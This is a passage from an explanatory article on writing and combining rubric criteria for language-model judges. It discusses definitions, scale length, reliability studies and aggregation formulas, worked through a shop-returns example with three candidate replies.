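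HelpSteer's "correctness" is a wider criterion than accuracy. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their annotators require a response to be free of mistakes and to cover everything in the instruction. One worked example asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the first response copies the passage's opening sentence. Nothing in it is false, yet the guidelines give it 1 out of 4 for correctness because it barely attempts the task. Under the definitions above, it would score high on accuracy and low on helpfulness. The combined criterion is a reasonable measure of whether a response does the task, but a developer can't tell from a low score whether to correct false statements or add missing ones, since the description for a score of 1 covers responses that are "mostly wrong or incomplete".

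Another response in the same example states that eye damage comes "especially from prolonged exposure" to screens. The passage doesn't mention prolonged exposure, but the response still gets 4 out of 4 for correctness. That may be fair if correctness means truth in general, but if it means agreement with the source text, the addition should lower the score. For summaries and replies based on a policy, the definition of correctness needs to name the document as the standard.

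A statement can also match the source and still mislead. Suppose a customer bought headphones in a sale 20 days ago and the reply is "You can return items within 30 days." The policy contains that rule, but it doesn't apply to her purchase. The judge should score the claim by how she will understand it, and mark it false because she will think she can return the headphones.

Self-contradiction belongs here too. A reply that gives 30 days in one sentence and 60 in another must be wrong at least once. HelpSteer counts contradictions under coherence. This makes sense when annotators have no source to check against, because the contradiction is then the only visible sign of an error.

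### Relevance

Helpfulness and relevance are easy to confuse because both depend on what the user wants. In these definitions, a reply loses points on helpfulness for omitting needed content and on relevance for adding content that doesn't belong. Reply B's omission of the repair therefore doesn't lower its relevance score. It loses a relevance point for mentioning the rule about sale items, which doesn't apply to full-price headphones. Reply A gets 5 for relevance because every sentence, including the false one, addresses her question.

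AgentEval defines relevance for UltraFeedback as how closely a response fits the user's "original request or topic". The request and the topic can be very different standards. A five-paragraph history of the shop's returns policy is on topic, but almost none of it serves the request. HelpSteer has no relevance criterion and penalizes irrelevance under correctness, where a completely irrelevant response gets 0 even if every statement in it is true.

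Judges are likely to disagree about whether unrequested advice is relevant. If the customer had a faulty phone, a good reply might tell her to back up her photos before the repair, even though she didn't ask about them. A practical test is to delete the sentence and check whether she would be worse off in doing what she set out to do. The backup advice counts as relevant because she could lose her photos without it, while deleting the rule about sale items would change nothing for her.

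Relevance applies to nearly every prompt, except requests such as "write me anything you like", where no content can be off topic.

### Clarity

A definition of clarity needs to specify the reader, because a paragraph about drug interactions can be clear to a pharmacist and incomprehensible to a patient. One of AgentEval's definitions rewards "plain language", which would penalise a good answer written for a specialist. HelpSteer avoids this by scoring vocabulary separately, under complexity, where a high score isn't necessarily good. A designer with only four criteria can get much the same effect by adding "for a customer with no technical knowledge" to the definition of clarity.

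Short replies aren't always clear. B takes two seconds to read, but the customer has to work out what the 30 days refer to and when they began. C contains the answer, but halfway through a very long sentence, so she will probably have to read it twice.

Repetition could count against either relevance or clarity, so the rubric should assign it to one of them. Clarity seems the better place, because a repeated sentence can still be relevant. HelpSteer's guidelines are inconsistent about repetition. Their definition of coherence requires that a response contain no "redundant or repeated information", but none of the five descriptions of score levels mentions it. If a response makes the same point three times in flawless prose, an annotator who follows the definition will lower the score, while one who follows the level descriptions will give it 4 out of 4.

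### "Not applicable" is not a low score

A judge needs a way to record that a criterion doesn't apply, and the program that reads the scores has to treat this as a missing value. Suppose four of ten replies only ask the customer for her order number and make no claims about the policy, while the other six get 5 for accuracy. The average is 3.0 if the judge records 0 for the four questions, but 5.0 if it marks them as not applicable, which correctly describes the replies that made claims.

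Roy and colleagues offer a template that could cause this error. To stop a criterion about code from affecting scores on other prompts, they add "Score 0 if the prompt does not request code" and keep 1 to 5 for the rest. This works if the program treats 0 as a flag, but if it includes the zeros in the average, an assistant that is never asked for code will get a very low score for coding.

It also matters whether a criterion's applicability depends on the prompt or the response. Roy and colleagues look only at the prompt when they measure how often criteria apply, so a criterion still applies when a response avoids the subject. Whether accuracy applies, as defined above, depends on the response. The reply "Please contact the shop" makes no claim about the policy, so it isn't graded on accuracy. This is tolerable because the same reply does badly on helpfulness. A designer should still track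 how often each system gets "not applicable", since a rising share may mean that its replies are becoming evasive.

### Five properties of a well-formed criterion

Roy and colleagues check that every criterion measures one behaviour (atomicity), contains no contradiction (internal consistency), depends only on what the judge can see (response observability), describes high and low scores concretely (operationalizability), and has clear limits (unambiguous scope).

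Here is a vague criterion of a familiar kind:

```
Accuracy: the reply gives correct and complete information and
inspires trust. Give 5 only if there are no errors. Small errors
are fine if the reply is useful.
```

It fails on all five properties:

| Property | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | Correctness, completeness and trust can each vary separately. | Keep correctness and move completeness to helpfulness. |
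| No contradiction | A useful reply with a small error both can and can't get 5. | Give each kind of error its own level. |
| Observable | The judge has no policy to check against and can't see the customer's trust. | Supply the policy and drop trust. |
| Concrete | "Small" has no definition. | Separate the claim the customer will act on from the details. |
| Clear scope | The judge has no rule for a reply without claims. | Add "not applicable". |

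With these repairs, the criterion becomes:

```
Accuracy is how far the policy below supports the reply's claims
about returns, repairs and refunds. The main claim is the one the
customer is most likely to act on.
```

5  = the policy backs every claim
4  = the policy backs the main claim and contradicts nothing,
     but doesn't cover every detail
3  = the policy backs the main claim but contradicts a detail
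2  = the policy neither backs nor contradicts the main claim
1  = the policy contradicts the main claim
NA = the reply makes no such claims

Score only what the reply claims, not what it leaves out.
Do not reward a confident tone or a mention of "our policy".
```

Reply A gets 1 because the customer will act on the 60 days. B and C get 5. The last line is meant to prevent rewarding a reply that sounds official but is wrong. Roy and colleagues use similar "do not reward" clauses when they repair criteria. They allow at most two per criterion and limit the whole text to 150 words, so that it stays readable after repeated repairs. The new version is within both limits.

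The paper gives two versions of the observability property. In the main text, a judge may use the prompt, the response and any context supplied with them. In the appendix, it may use only the prompt and the response. The new accuracy criterion meets only the first version. That broader version is the sensible one here, since the stricter one would rule out every criterion that compares a response with a document.

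Three language models voted on whether each criterion had each property. AgentEval's versions of the four familiar criteria averaged between 3.0 and 3.75 of the five properties, depending on the collection. AutoRule's criteria averaged 2.1, probably because many of them pack several demands into one sentence. For example, one AutoRule criterion requires code to be functional, modular and ready for production, with error handling, modern tools and platform optimisations.

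But good form isn't evidence that a criterion is worth having, because a precise criterion can still reward the wrong thing. Judges predicted preferences better with AutoRule's badly formed criteria than with Roy and colleagues' unfiltered set, whose form score was 4.2 out of five. The preference filter made that set more accurate but lowered its form score to 3.8. The check also covers each criterion separately, so somebody has to read the whole set to find conflicts between criteria, such as the HH-RLHF pair about false premises.

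### Scales and anchors

A scale with $n$ levels has $n-1$ boundaries, and the judge needs a reason to place a response above or below each one. A yes/no scale has one boundary, while a seven-point scale has six.

A yes/no scale suits a rule that a reply either keeps or breaks, such as "states whether the customer can return the item". It suits clarity less well. If the question is whether a customer can follow the reply in one reading, B and C both get "no", although C is harder to follow. A three-point scale adds a middle level, and three levels are often all that a designer can describe distinctly. A five-point scale can separate an unsupported detail from a false one, as the accuracy criterion does. A seven-point scale requires still finer distinctions. If a designer can describe only three kinds of reply and fills the other four levels with words like "fairly", "mostly" and "very", the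 rubric leaves those four levels undefined.

HelpSteer has both good and weak anchors. A response that scores 3 out of 4 for coherence may have "one or two places" with confusing wording, which an annotator can count. The anchor for a helpfulness score of 3 is weak because almost any response has "some room for improvement".

Weak anchors may have done limited harm in that project because the annotators had other help. Wang and colleagues gave them five example prompts, each with two or three scored responses, and a training course that ended with a test on 35 more. A judge prompt that contains only the level descriptions lacks this help, but scored examples can replace some of it. Replies A, B and C would make good anchors for the shop, particularly A, which shows that a fluent reply can get 1 for accuracy. In a general rubric, a judge may attach too much weight to the subject of the examples,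 and Roy and colleagues ban topic-specific examples from the criteria they repair. This is much less of a concern for a judge that only sees questions about returns.

Counting how often a judge uses each level is also useful, because a judge that gives only 3, 4 and 5 is using a three-point scale, even if the prompt specifies more levels.

### What detail and longer scales change

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of instructions and scale length directly. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that developed around exams, uses pupils' answers to estimate how able each pupil is and how well each question separates strong pupils from weak ones. In this study, the responses being graded take the place of the pupils, and different versions of a judge prompt replace the questions.

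Each judge scored the same responses with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. The meaning stayed the same, so a reliable judge should have behaved the same way each time. The model behind the analysis is

$$P(Y_{pj} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

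where $Y_{pj}$ is the score that response $j$ gets under prompt version $p$. The quality of the response, as this judge perceives it, is $\theta_j$, and it is the same for all four versions. The boundary $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring $k$ or higher, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the prompt version separates responses on either side of a boundary.

The study draws two measures from this model. One is prompt consistency, $C_V$. For each prompt version, the researchers group responses by score and measure how much the estimated quality varies within the groups. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of that figure across the four versions, divided by its mean. If the four figures are 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, $C_V$ is below 0.1, which the study treats as acceptable. If they are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, it is above 0.3. The other measure is marginal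 reliability,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the quality estimates}}{\text{variance of the quality estimates} + \text{average uncertainty}}$$

where the average uncertainty is the mean variance of the individual estimates. At $\rho = 0.7$, the study's minimum, 70% of the variation reflects differences between responses and 30% is measurement error.

The seven judges, all from 2024 or 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and two models each from the Qwen3 and Llama 4 families. None met both thresholds on every criterion. Of HelpSteer2's five criteria, coherence had the lowest $\rho$ for all seven judges, between 0.40 and 0.68. One likely reason is that most modern responses are coherent, which leaves little variation to measure. Clarity probably also varies little in many products.

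Choi, Park and colleagues then changed the prompts for the Topical-Chat dialogue collection. They tried more detailed instructions, detailed instructions with written reasoning before the score, and longer scales. The table averages their results for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, which originally had three-point scales. It covers six judges and leaves out GPT-4o-mini, which reacted differently to the reasoning step.

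| Instructions | Scale | $C_V$ (lower is better) | $\rho$ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 3 points | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| detailed | 3 points | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| detailed, with reasoning | 3 points | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| original | 5 points | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| original | 7 points | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| detailed, with reasoning | 5 points | 0.19 | 0.91 |

Detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt. Across 30 combinations of judge and criterion, including those with two yes/no criteria, $C_V$ fell in 22, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. The instructions did not improve $\rho$.

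The evidence for the reasoning step is less convincing. Choi, Park and colleagues describe it as a further improvement, but it improved average consistency across the five criteria for only four of the seven judges. GPT-4o-mini's $C_V$ rose from 0.15 with detailed instructions to 0.33 with reasoning added, and the gain from reasoning disappears if the average includes GPT-4o-mini. A designer should test this step on the judge they plan to use.

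Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised $\rho$ for every judge on all three criteria. A seven-point scale brought no further gain on average and made scores somewhat less consistent. Part of the first improvement is automatic, because a five-point score can carry more information than a three-point one. The limited information in a short scale also helps explain why understandability, a yes/no criterion, had a $\rho$ of only 0.34 to 0.53 with the original prompt. Qwen3-30B scored it very consistently, with a $C_V$ of 0.03, but still had a $\rho$ of only 0.53. A low $\rho$ is therefore not a reason to replace a yes/no criterion with a longer scale if the underlying rule really is yes or no.

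These results come from a single dialogue collection, and each $C_V$ is based on only four prompt versions, so small differences in the table mean little. The evidence still favours a five-point scale over a three-point one for qualities that come in degrees, provided the designer can describe all five points, but it doesn't support using seven.

Neither measure uses human scores. A judge without the shop's policy could give reply A full marks for accuracy under all four prompt versions and so look very reliable. Choi, Park and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with human ratings and found moderate correlations on text tasks, about 0.2 to 0.5.

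### Whether judges follow the definitions

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss et al., 2024) tested several judge models with increasingly detailed descriptions of the quality to be scored. Highly detailed instructions improved agreement with human ratings only slightly, which casts doubt on how much careful wording helps. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, involves no instructions, yet it sometimes matched human ratings better than the judges' scores did, especially for writing quality. One explanation is that the judges were mostly applying a general sense of good text acquired in training.

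The 2026 results are compatible with that finding and make it more specific. Detailed instructions improved consistency in the item response theory study, which is not the same as improving agreement with people. Judges respond to criteria to some extent, since Roy and colleagues' unfiltered set made them clearly worse on UltraFeedback. A definition's wording probably matters most where it differs from what the judge would reward anyway, as with the instruction to assume that a reply's statements are true.

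The shop can use reply A to test whether the judge follows the definition of helpfulness it is given. The judge scores the reply's helpfulness twice, with the policy in the prompt both times. One version of the criterion tells the judge to assume that every statement is true, and the other tells it to count only what the customer would actually gain. A judge that follows the wording should give about 5 and then about 1. If it gives 3 both times, it is using a built-in notion of helpfulness instead, and refining the definition further would not help with that model. B and C, which contain nothing false, should get nearly the same score under both versions. A few dozen replies of each kind would be enough for the test.

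## Collecting the scores and combining them into one grade

Once the shop has its definitions, it still has to decide how to ask the judge for scores and how to combine the four scores into one grade. The choice of formula alone can decide the winner, since replies A, B and C each come first under at least one commonly used formula.

### One call or several

A program can ask the judge to score a reply on every criterion in one call, or make a separate call for each criterion. For three replies and four criteria, that means three calls or 12. The main reason to make separate calls is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a response pulls its separate scores together. A judge that has just given reply A a 5 for helpfulness may score its accuracy too high. But a judge that sees the whole list may be better at counting each fault under only one criterion, and a single call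 is cheaper.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared the options with human ratings on two tasks. The first was grading student essays. Trained raters had given the essays overall grades, and a second collection supplied scores for qualities such as organisation and word choice. The second task was checking whether 250 responses followed their instructions. Three experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about the parts of the instruction. The judge models were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both released in 2024.

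The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge gave it, instead of using only the number the judge printed. For example, a judge that put 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gave a score of 4.4. The researchers measured agreement between the judge and people with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if both put every pair of responses in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The essay figures below are averages over 13 combinations of essay task and criterion.

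| Task | How the judge gave its scores | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | all criteria in one call | 0.549 | 0.574 |
| Essays | one call per criterion | 0.552 | 0.603 |
| Essays | one call per criterion, with examples and context | 0.604 | 0.598 |
| Instructions | all questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Instructions | one call per question | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Instructions | one call per question, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
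| Instructions | one overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Instructions | one overall score, with examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |

Separate calls made the biggest difference on the yes/no questions. When the judges answered all of an instruction's questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes", and their agreement with the experts nearly disappeared. On the essays, the effect of scoring one criterion at a time depended on the judge. Llama agreed with people significantly better on 11 of the 13 combinations and significantly worse on none. GPT-4o did significantly better on six and significantly worse on four.

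Examples also affected the judges differently. The edited essay prompts included some context and three sample essays, one high-scoring, one middling and one low-scoring. Compared with separate calls alone, these additions improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 combinations, but improved Llama's on two and lowered it on three. Examples added little to the yes/no questions, perhaps because they came from other instructions with different questions. If the shop uses replies A, B and C as anchors, it should check that they help its chosen judge.

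Splitting a grade into criteria didn't reliably bring the judges' scores closer to human ratings. On one essay task, four of GPT-4o's five criterion scores from a single call matched human ratings better than its overall grade did. On the other two tasks, the overall grade did better in six of eight cases. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the first task's overall rubric combines many decisions into one grade. But Llama used the same rubric, and its overall grade matched human ratings better than all five of its criterion scores did, so the explanation fits only one of the two judges. The comparison is also imperfect because the overall grades and criterion scores are measured against different human ratings.

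### Recent judges and the cost of separate calls

Newer judge models seem less sensitive to this choice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on 1,021 texts that people had scored, including essays, chatbot replies, dialogues and chemistry answers. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts per method. When shown the whole rubric, the judge still returned a verdict and an explanation for every criterion.

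Three judges and nine test sets give 27 comparisons, and accuracy changed significantly in only four of them. Seeing the whole rubric raised accuracy on essays by English learners, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on HelpSteer2. In 16 cases the two methods were equivalent to within five points, and the other seven were inconclusive. All six comparisons on yes/no checklists were among the 16, so the bias towards "yes" that ruined the 2024 judges' single-call scores did not recur.

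The essay gains may not reflect better judgment. All three judges graded the learners' essays more harshly than people did, and Luna's scores averaged 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 too low with the whole rubric. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. The whole-rubric runs were also done eight days after the others, so an unannounced model update could have contributed.

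Judging each criterion in a separate call required 4.9 times as many requests as judging them all together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, and it has to write about every criterion either way. When a request contains the whole rubric, a single failure can lose every score for that response. DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts to five failed requests this way, but lost only nine verdicts to nine failed requests when it judged one criterion at a time.

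For four criteria and a recent judge, a single call is a sensible starting point. The shop can then also score a few hundred human-graded replies with a separate call for each criterion, and pay for the extra calls only if they improve agreement with the human grades.

### Listing the claims or listing what the answer needs

A judge can also break up the text it is grading. Many fact-checking systems have the judge list the separate claims in a response and verify each one. This catches false statements but not omissions.

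Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested how much this matters. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four kinds of prompt, each using a single call. The first had the judge list the candidate's claims, the second had it list the reference's claims and look for each in the candidate, and the third had it do both. The fourth was holistic, with a rubric that mentioned correctness and completeness but told the judge not to list claims.

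The test used three collections of 200 questions, with two candidates each. One candidate copied the reference exactly. The other was a common misconception in TruthfulQA, half of the answers to an ambiguous question in ASQA, and half of a list in QAMPARI. The table gives average accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

| What the judge lists | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Half-answers (ASQA) | Half-lists (QAMPARI) |
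|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (holistic) | 95.6% | 75.6% | 99.4% |
| the candidate's claims | 97.2% | 63.1% | 95.2% |
| the reference's claims | 97.1% | 92.5% | 99.6% |
| both | 97.6% | 81.9% | 98.8% |

Listing the candidate's claims worked well for misconceptions but badly for half-answers. GPT-4.1 graded only 16% of half-answers as partial when it listed the candidate's claims, compared with 87% when it listed the reference answer's claims. The holistic prompt fell between the two. Listing the reference's claims used 28–29% more tokens than the holistic prompt on ASQA. On QAMPARI it used 63–69% more for almost no gain, because the holistic prompt was already nearly perfect.

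The ranking also depends on whether omissions count as faults. When Zhang labelled 60 cases by hand using a looser standard of completeness, listing the candidate's claims beat the holistic prompt for every judge. The sample is small and one person labelled it, but the reversal makes sense because an incomplete answer with no false claims can pass under the looser standard.

The shop defines accuracy and helpfulness separately, so the judge can use a different list to check each. For accuracy, it can list the reply's claims and check them against the policy. For helpfulness, it can list what the customer needs to know and look for each item in the reply. Every claim in reply B is true, so the judge would find no errors with the first list, but with the second it would find that the reply leaves out the free repair.

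### Six formulas and three replies

Let $s_i(x)$ be the score of reply $x$ on criterion $i$, and let $k$ be the number of criteria. The scores for helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and clarity, in that order, are 5, 1, 5, 5 for reply A; 3, 5, 4, 3 for reply B; and 4, 5, 3, 2 for reply C.

| Rule | Formula | Result for the shop | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i s_i(x)$ | A 4.0, B 3.75, C 3.5 | A |
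| Weighted mean | $\sum_i w_i s_i(x)$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 | with 0.4 for accuracy and 0.2 for each other criterion: A 3.4, B 4.0, C 3.8 | B |
| Gate | the equal mean if $s_{\text{accuracy}}(x) \geq 3$, otherwise 0 | A 0, B 3.75, C 3.5 | B |
| Strict priority | $x$ beats $y$ if $s_j(x) > s_j(y)$, where $j$ is the first criterion in the order of priority on which they differ | A loses on accuracy; B and C tie on accuracy, and C wins on helpfulness | C |
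| Majority of criteria | $x$ beats $y$ if it scores higher on more criteria than $y$ does: $\#\{i: s_i(x) > s_i(y)\} > \#\{i: s_i(y) > s_i(x)\}$ | A beats B and C by 3 to 1; B beats C by 2 to 1 | A |
| Pareto dominance | $x$ beats $y$ if $s_i(x) \geq s_i(y)$ for every $i$ and $s_i(x) > s_i(y)$ for at least one | every reply is better than each rival on something | none |

The equal mean counts a point of accuracy the same as a point of clarity, so it isn't as neutral as it looks. Reply A scores four points lower than B on accuracy but five points higher on the other criteria combined, so A gets the higher mean despite its false promise.

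With a larger weight on accuracy, B wins. If accuracy has weight $w$ and the other three criteria share the rest equally, the two grades are

$$A = w + 5(1-w) = 5 - 4w, \qquad B = 5w + \frac{10}{3}(1-w) = \frac{10 + 5w}{3}$$

A and B score the same at $w = 5/17$, or about 0.29. Equal weighting gives accuracy a weight of 0.25, so a small increase reverses the order of A and B. A designer can run this calculation on a few cases where the right order is obvious to find which weights are acceptable before debating whether accuracy's weight should be 0.35 or 0.4.

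How the criteria are defined matters as much as how they are weighted. If helpfulness means actual benefit to the customer, A's helpfulness score falls from 5 to 1 and its equally weighted mean falls from 4.0 to 3.0, so B wins with no change to the formula. But under that definition the false promise counts against A twice, so a designer who also gives accuracy a larger weight may penalise it more than intended.

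A gate prevents high scores on other criteria from making up for a false promise, but it also makes the grade depend heavily on one boundary. A reply keeps its full grade with an accuracy score of 3 and gets zero with a 2, so the grade will be unstable if the judge sometimes gives the same reply a 2 and sometimes a 3. The gate should therefore be at a boundary the judge can identify reliably, such as whether the policy contradicts the reply's main claim. The program also needs a rule for when every reply fails, such as passing the question to a member of the shop's staff.

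Under strict priority, clarity can never make up for an inaccuracy, however small. The rule favours C, the hardest reply to read, because relevance and clarity are never compared. Decimal scores can change the result. If B has 5.00 for accuracy and C has 4.98, perhaps because the program averages several runs, B wins and the helpfulness scores have no effect. The designer can treat small differences as ties, but then has to decide what counts as small.

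Majority voting ignores the size of each win. A's four-point deficit on accuracy counts as one vote against it, and its one-point lead over B on relevance cancels that vote. An advantage is that the rule doesn't assume the steps on a scale are equal in size. GOPO, a training method by Choi and colleagues, similarly replaces the scores of a group of responses with evenly spaced ranks, from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst.

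Voting by criterion can also produce a cycle with no winner. Suppose three replies are scored on three criteria. The first gets 3, 2 and 1, the second gets 1, 3 and 2, and the third gets 2, 1 and 3. The second beats the first by two votes to one, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Adding a criterion that nearly repeats another gives one quality two votes.

One reply Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Ranking replies by dominance requires no judgment about which criterion matters more, but it often leaves two replies unranked. If $k$ criteria were independent and there were no ties, one of two replies would dominate the other with probability $2^{1-k}$, which is one in eight for four criteria and one in 128 for eight. Dominance is still useful for checking a formula, because no sensible formula should rank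 a reply below one it dominates.

Huynh and colleagues used Pareto dominance to compare essays' criterion scores with their overall grades, because the two essay collections had slightly different criteria and any choice of weights would have been arbitrary. For the instruction task, they used the share of yes answers. They conclude that strict rules such as Pareto dominance tend to lower agreement with people. This is plausible, because disagreement on one criterion can undo a win. However, their main results use a different rule for each task, so the effect of the rule is hard to separate from the effect of the task.

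The program should do the arithmetic. If the judge also gives an overall verdict, the verdict may not follow from its own criterion scores.

### Scores that are missing

When a criterion doesn't apply, the usual solution is to leave it out and divide by the weights that remain:

$$\text{grade}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} w_i s_i(x)}{\sum_{i \in K} w_i}$$

where $K$ is the set of criteria that apply to the reply. Autorubric, the grading software from Rao and Callison-Burch, does this by default for criteria that the judge can't assess.

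This can reward evasion. The reply "Please contact the shop", for example, gets no accuracy score. If it gets 1 for helpfulness and 5 for both relevance and clarity, its equally weighted mean is 3.67. That puts it above reply C, which has 3.5 and answers both of the customer's questions. With the weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the evasive reply still has 3.67, but C rises to 3.8. A minimum score for helpfulness is a more dependable remedy because it doesn't depend on the other scores.

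A gate needs its own rule for missing scores. If the program reads a missing accuracy score as zero, it will reject every reply that only asks for an order number. If it passes replies with missing scores, it needs another check for evasive replies.

### Weights that come from data

Designers can fit weights to human preferences instead of choosing them. The simplest way is to use the weighted sum as the score $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives

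$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i (s_i(x) - s_i(y))}}$$

and then find the weights that best predict which response people chose. The weights don't have to add up to 1 here, because their overall size reflects how consistently people follow the criteria.

A published set of weights comes from the successor to HelpSteer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained a reward model to predict the same five criteria and combined its scores as

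$$0.65 \cdot \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \cdot \text{correctness} + 0.45 \cdot \text{coherence}$$

with nothing for complexity or verbosity. They chose these weights because they best separated the preferred from the rejected responses in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. A fair test of the weights would need other pairs.

Correctness has the largest weight, but how weight is divided between correctness and helpfulness matters little because the human scores for the two had a correlation of 0.943. Together they have about three quarters of the total weight, most of which goes to a single quality they share.

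The influence of a criterion also depends on how much its scores vary. A criterion on which every reply gets 5 has no effect on the ranking at any weight. Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but most responses in HelpSteer2 were coherent, and the standard deviation of the coherence scores was only 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness and correctness. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the human scores reduces coherence's share to about 14%. This estimate is rough because it ignores correlations and because the reward model's scores may vary differently from the human scores.

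### Weights that change with the prompt

One set of weights may not suit every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that safety should count heavily for a prompt that could easily lead to a dangerous response, and much less for a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 scores from eight datasets, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network takes the prompt as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. They call this network a gating layer, but unlike the gates described above, it doesn't set a condition that a response must pass.

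ArmoRM's grade for response $x$ to prompt $p$ is

$$R(p,x) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(p)\,\bigl(s_i(p,x) - \lambda_i v(p,x)\bigr)$$

where $g_i(p)$ is the weight of criterion $i$ for this prompt and $v$ is the verbosity score. The term with $\lambda_i$ is a correction for length. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative would have passed this on to the grade. The researchers therefore chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

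The correction can also penalize useful detail. Suppose two replies to the shop's customer differ only in that one explains the free repair. That reply is better but also longer, so the correction could take away part of the credit it earned for the explanation.

The researchers first fitted the 19 scores to existing ratings. They then froze the scoring part of the model and used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula to train only the weighting network on ten collections of preference pairs. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model whose network it reused. The largest gains were on difficult chat prompts, from 65.1 to 76.8, and on reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. Accuracy on easy chat prompts fell from 99.4 to 96.9.

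These results don't isolate the benefit of changing the weights from prompt to prompt, because Wang and colleagues don't report how the same 19 scores perform with fixed weights. Some of the gain could come from the extra ratings and preference data. Researchers still often study ArmoRM, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining how reward models work internally, uses it as one of two test models.

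Prompt-dependent weights also make grades harder to compare across prompts. All replies to one prompt share the same weights, so their ranking has a clear meaning. But a 4.0 for a returns question, where accuracy might have half the weight, means something different from a 4.0 for a request for gift ideas, where accuracy might have a tenth. This is a problem for benchmarks that average grades over many prompts.

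A simpler option is to choose one set of weights for each kind of prompt. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. It grades an agent's work on safe choice of tools, safe inputs to those tools, safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Each criterion's weight, from 0 to 3, depends on whether the task is harmful, sensitive or harmless. The researchers chose the weights by testing alternatives. Weights set this way are less flexible than a network that reads every prompt, but people can see them and argue about them.

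Learned weights have the same weakness as the preference filter, because the choices of customers who don't know the policy will lower the weight for accuracy. It makes sense to learn weights for qualities that raters can judge, such as clarity and relevance, and to set the weight or minimum for accuracy by hand.

### When a good score may offset a bad one

A mean always lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. This suits relevance and clarity in the shop, since a customer may well accept an unnecessary sentence in return for an easier explanation, and she experiences and can see both the benefit and the drawback.

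Adding scores together doesn't suit accuracy, because the value of the other qualities depends on it. Clear instructions for posting the headphones are useful only if the shop will accept them. If the response wrongly promises that it will, the clarity does harm, because the customer is more likely to act on the promise. Adding points for clarity then raises the grade for something that made the response worse.

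A geometric mean is a compromise between an ordinary mean and a gate. It multiplies the $k$ scores and takes the $k$th root, so one very low score pulls the grade down sharply. For the shop it gives A 3.34, B 3.66 and C 3.31, so B ranks first but A still ranks above C. The result also depends on where the scale begins. If the shop used 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, A's accuracy score would be 0 and so would its grade.

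A penalty can also fail to work as a gate. In Loye and colleagues' system, a response that breaks a non-negotiable rule gets a penalty score on the criterion that contains the rule, and the program then averages that criterion with the others. Scores run from −1 to 1. With equal weights, a penalty score of −1 and scores of 1 on the other three criteria would still average 0.5, so a rule that is meant to be non-negotiable has to apply to the final grade.

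The same system does have a gate that gives unfinished work a fixed score of −0.5. Finished work can score −1 or lower if it breaks enough rules, so an agent that was going to fail badly would score higher by not finishing. The grade for failing a gate needs to be lower than any grade a response can get after passing it, unless the designer prefers the failure to a poor pass.

The best rule also depends on what the shop will do with the grade. If it has to choose one of the three replies, an accuracy gate followed by a mean selects B, which is correct and fairly easy to read. But the shop originally wanted to know which replies could go out without a human check, and B still leaves out the repair. The shop could instead require at least 4 for both accuracy and helpfulness, which only C would pass. If it also required at least 3 for clarity, all three replies would go back for revision.

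## Testing whether the criteria measure different things

Suppose the shop scores 500 replies and finds that helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and clarity nearly always rise and fall together. The replies may be good or bad on all four criteria. Or the judge may be giving each reply one overall rating and repeating it for every criterion, in which case the shop can't use the separate scores to work out what to fix.

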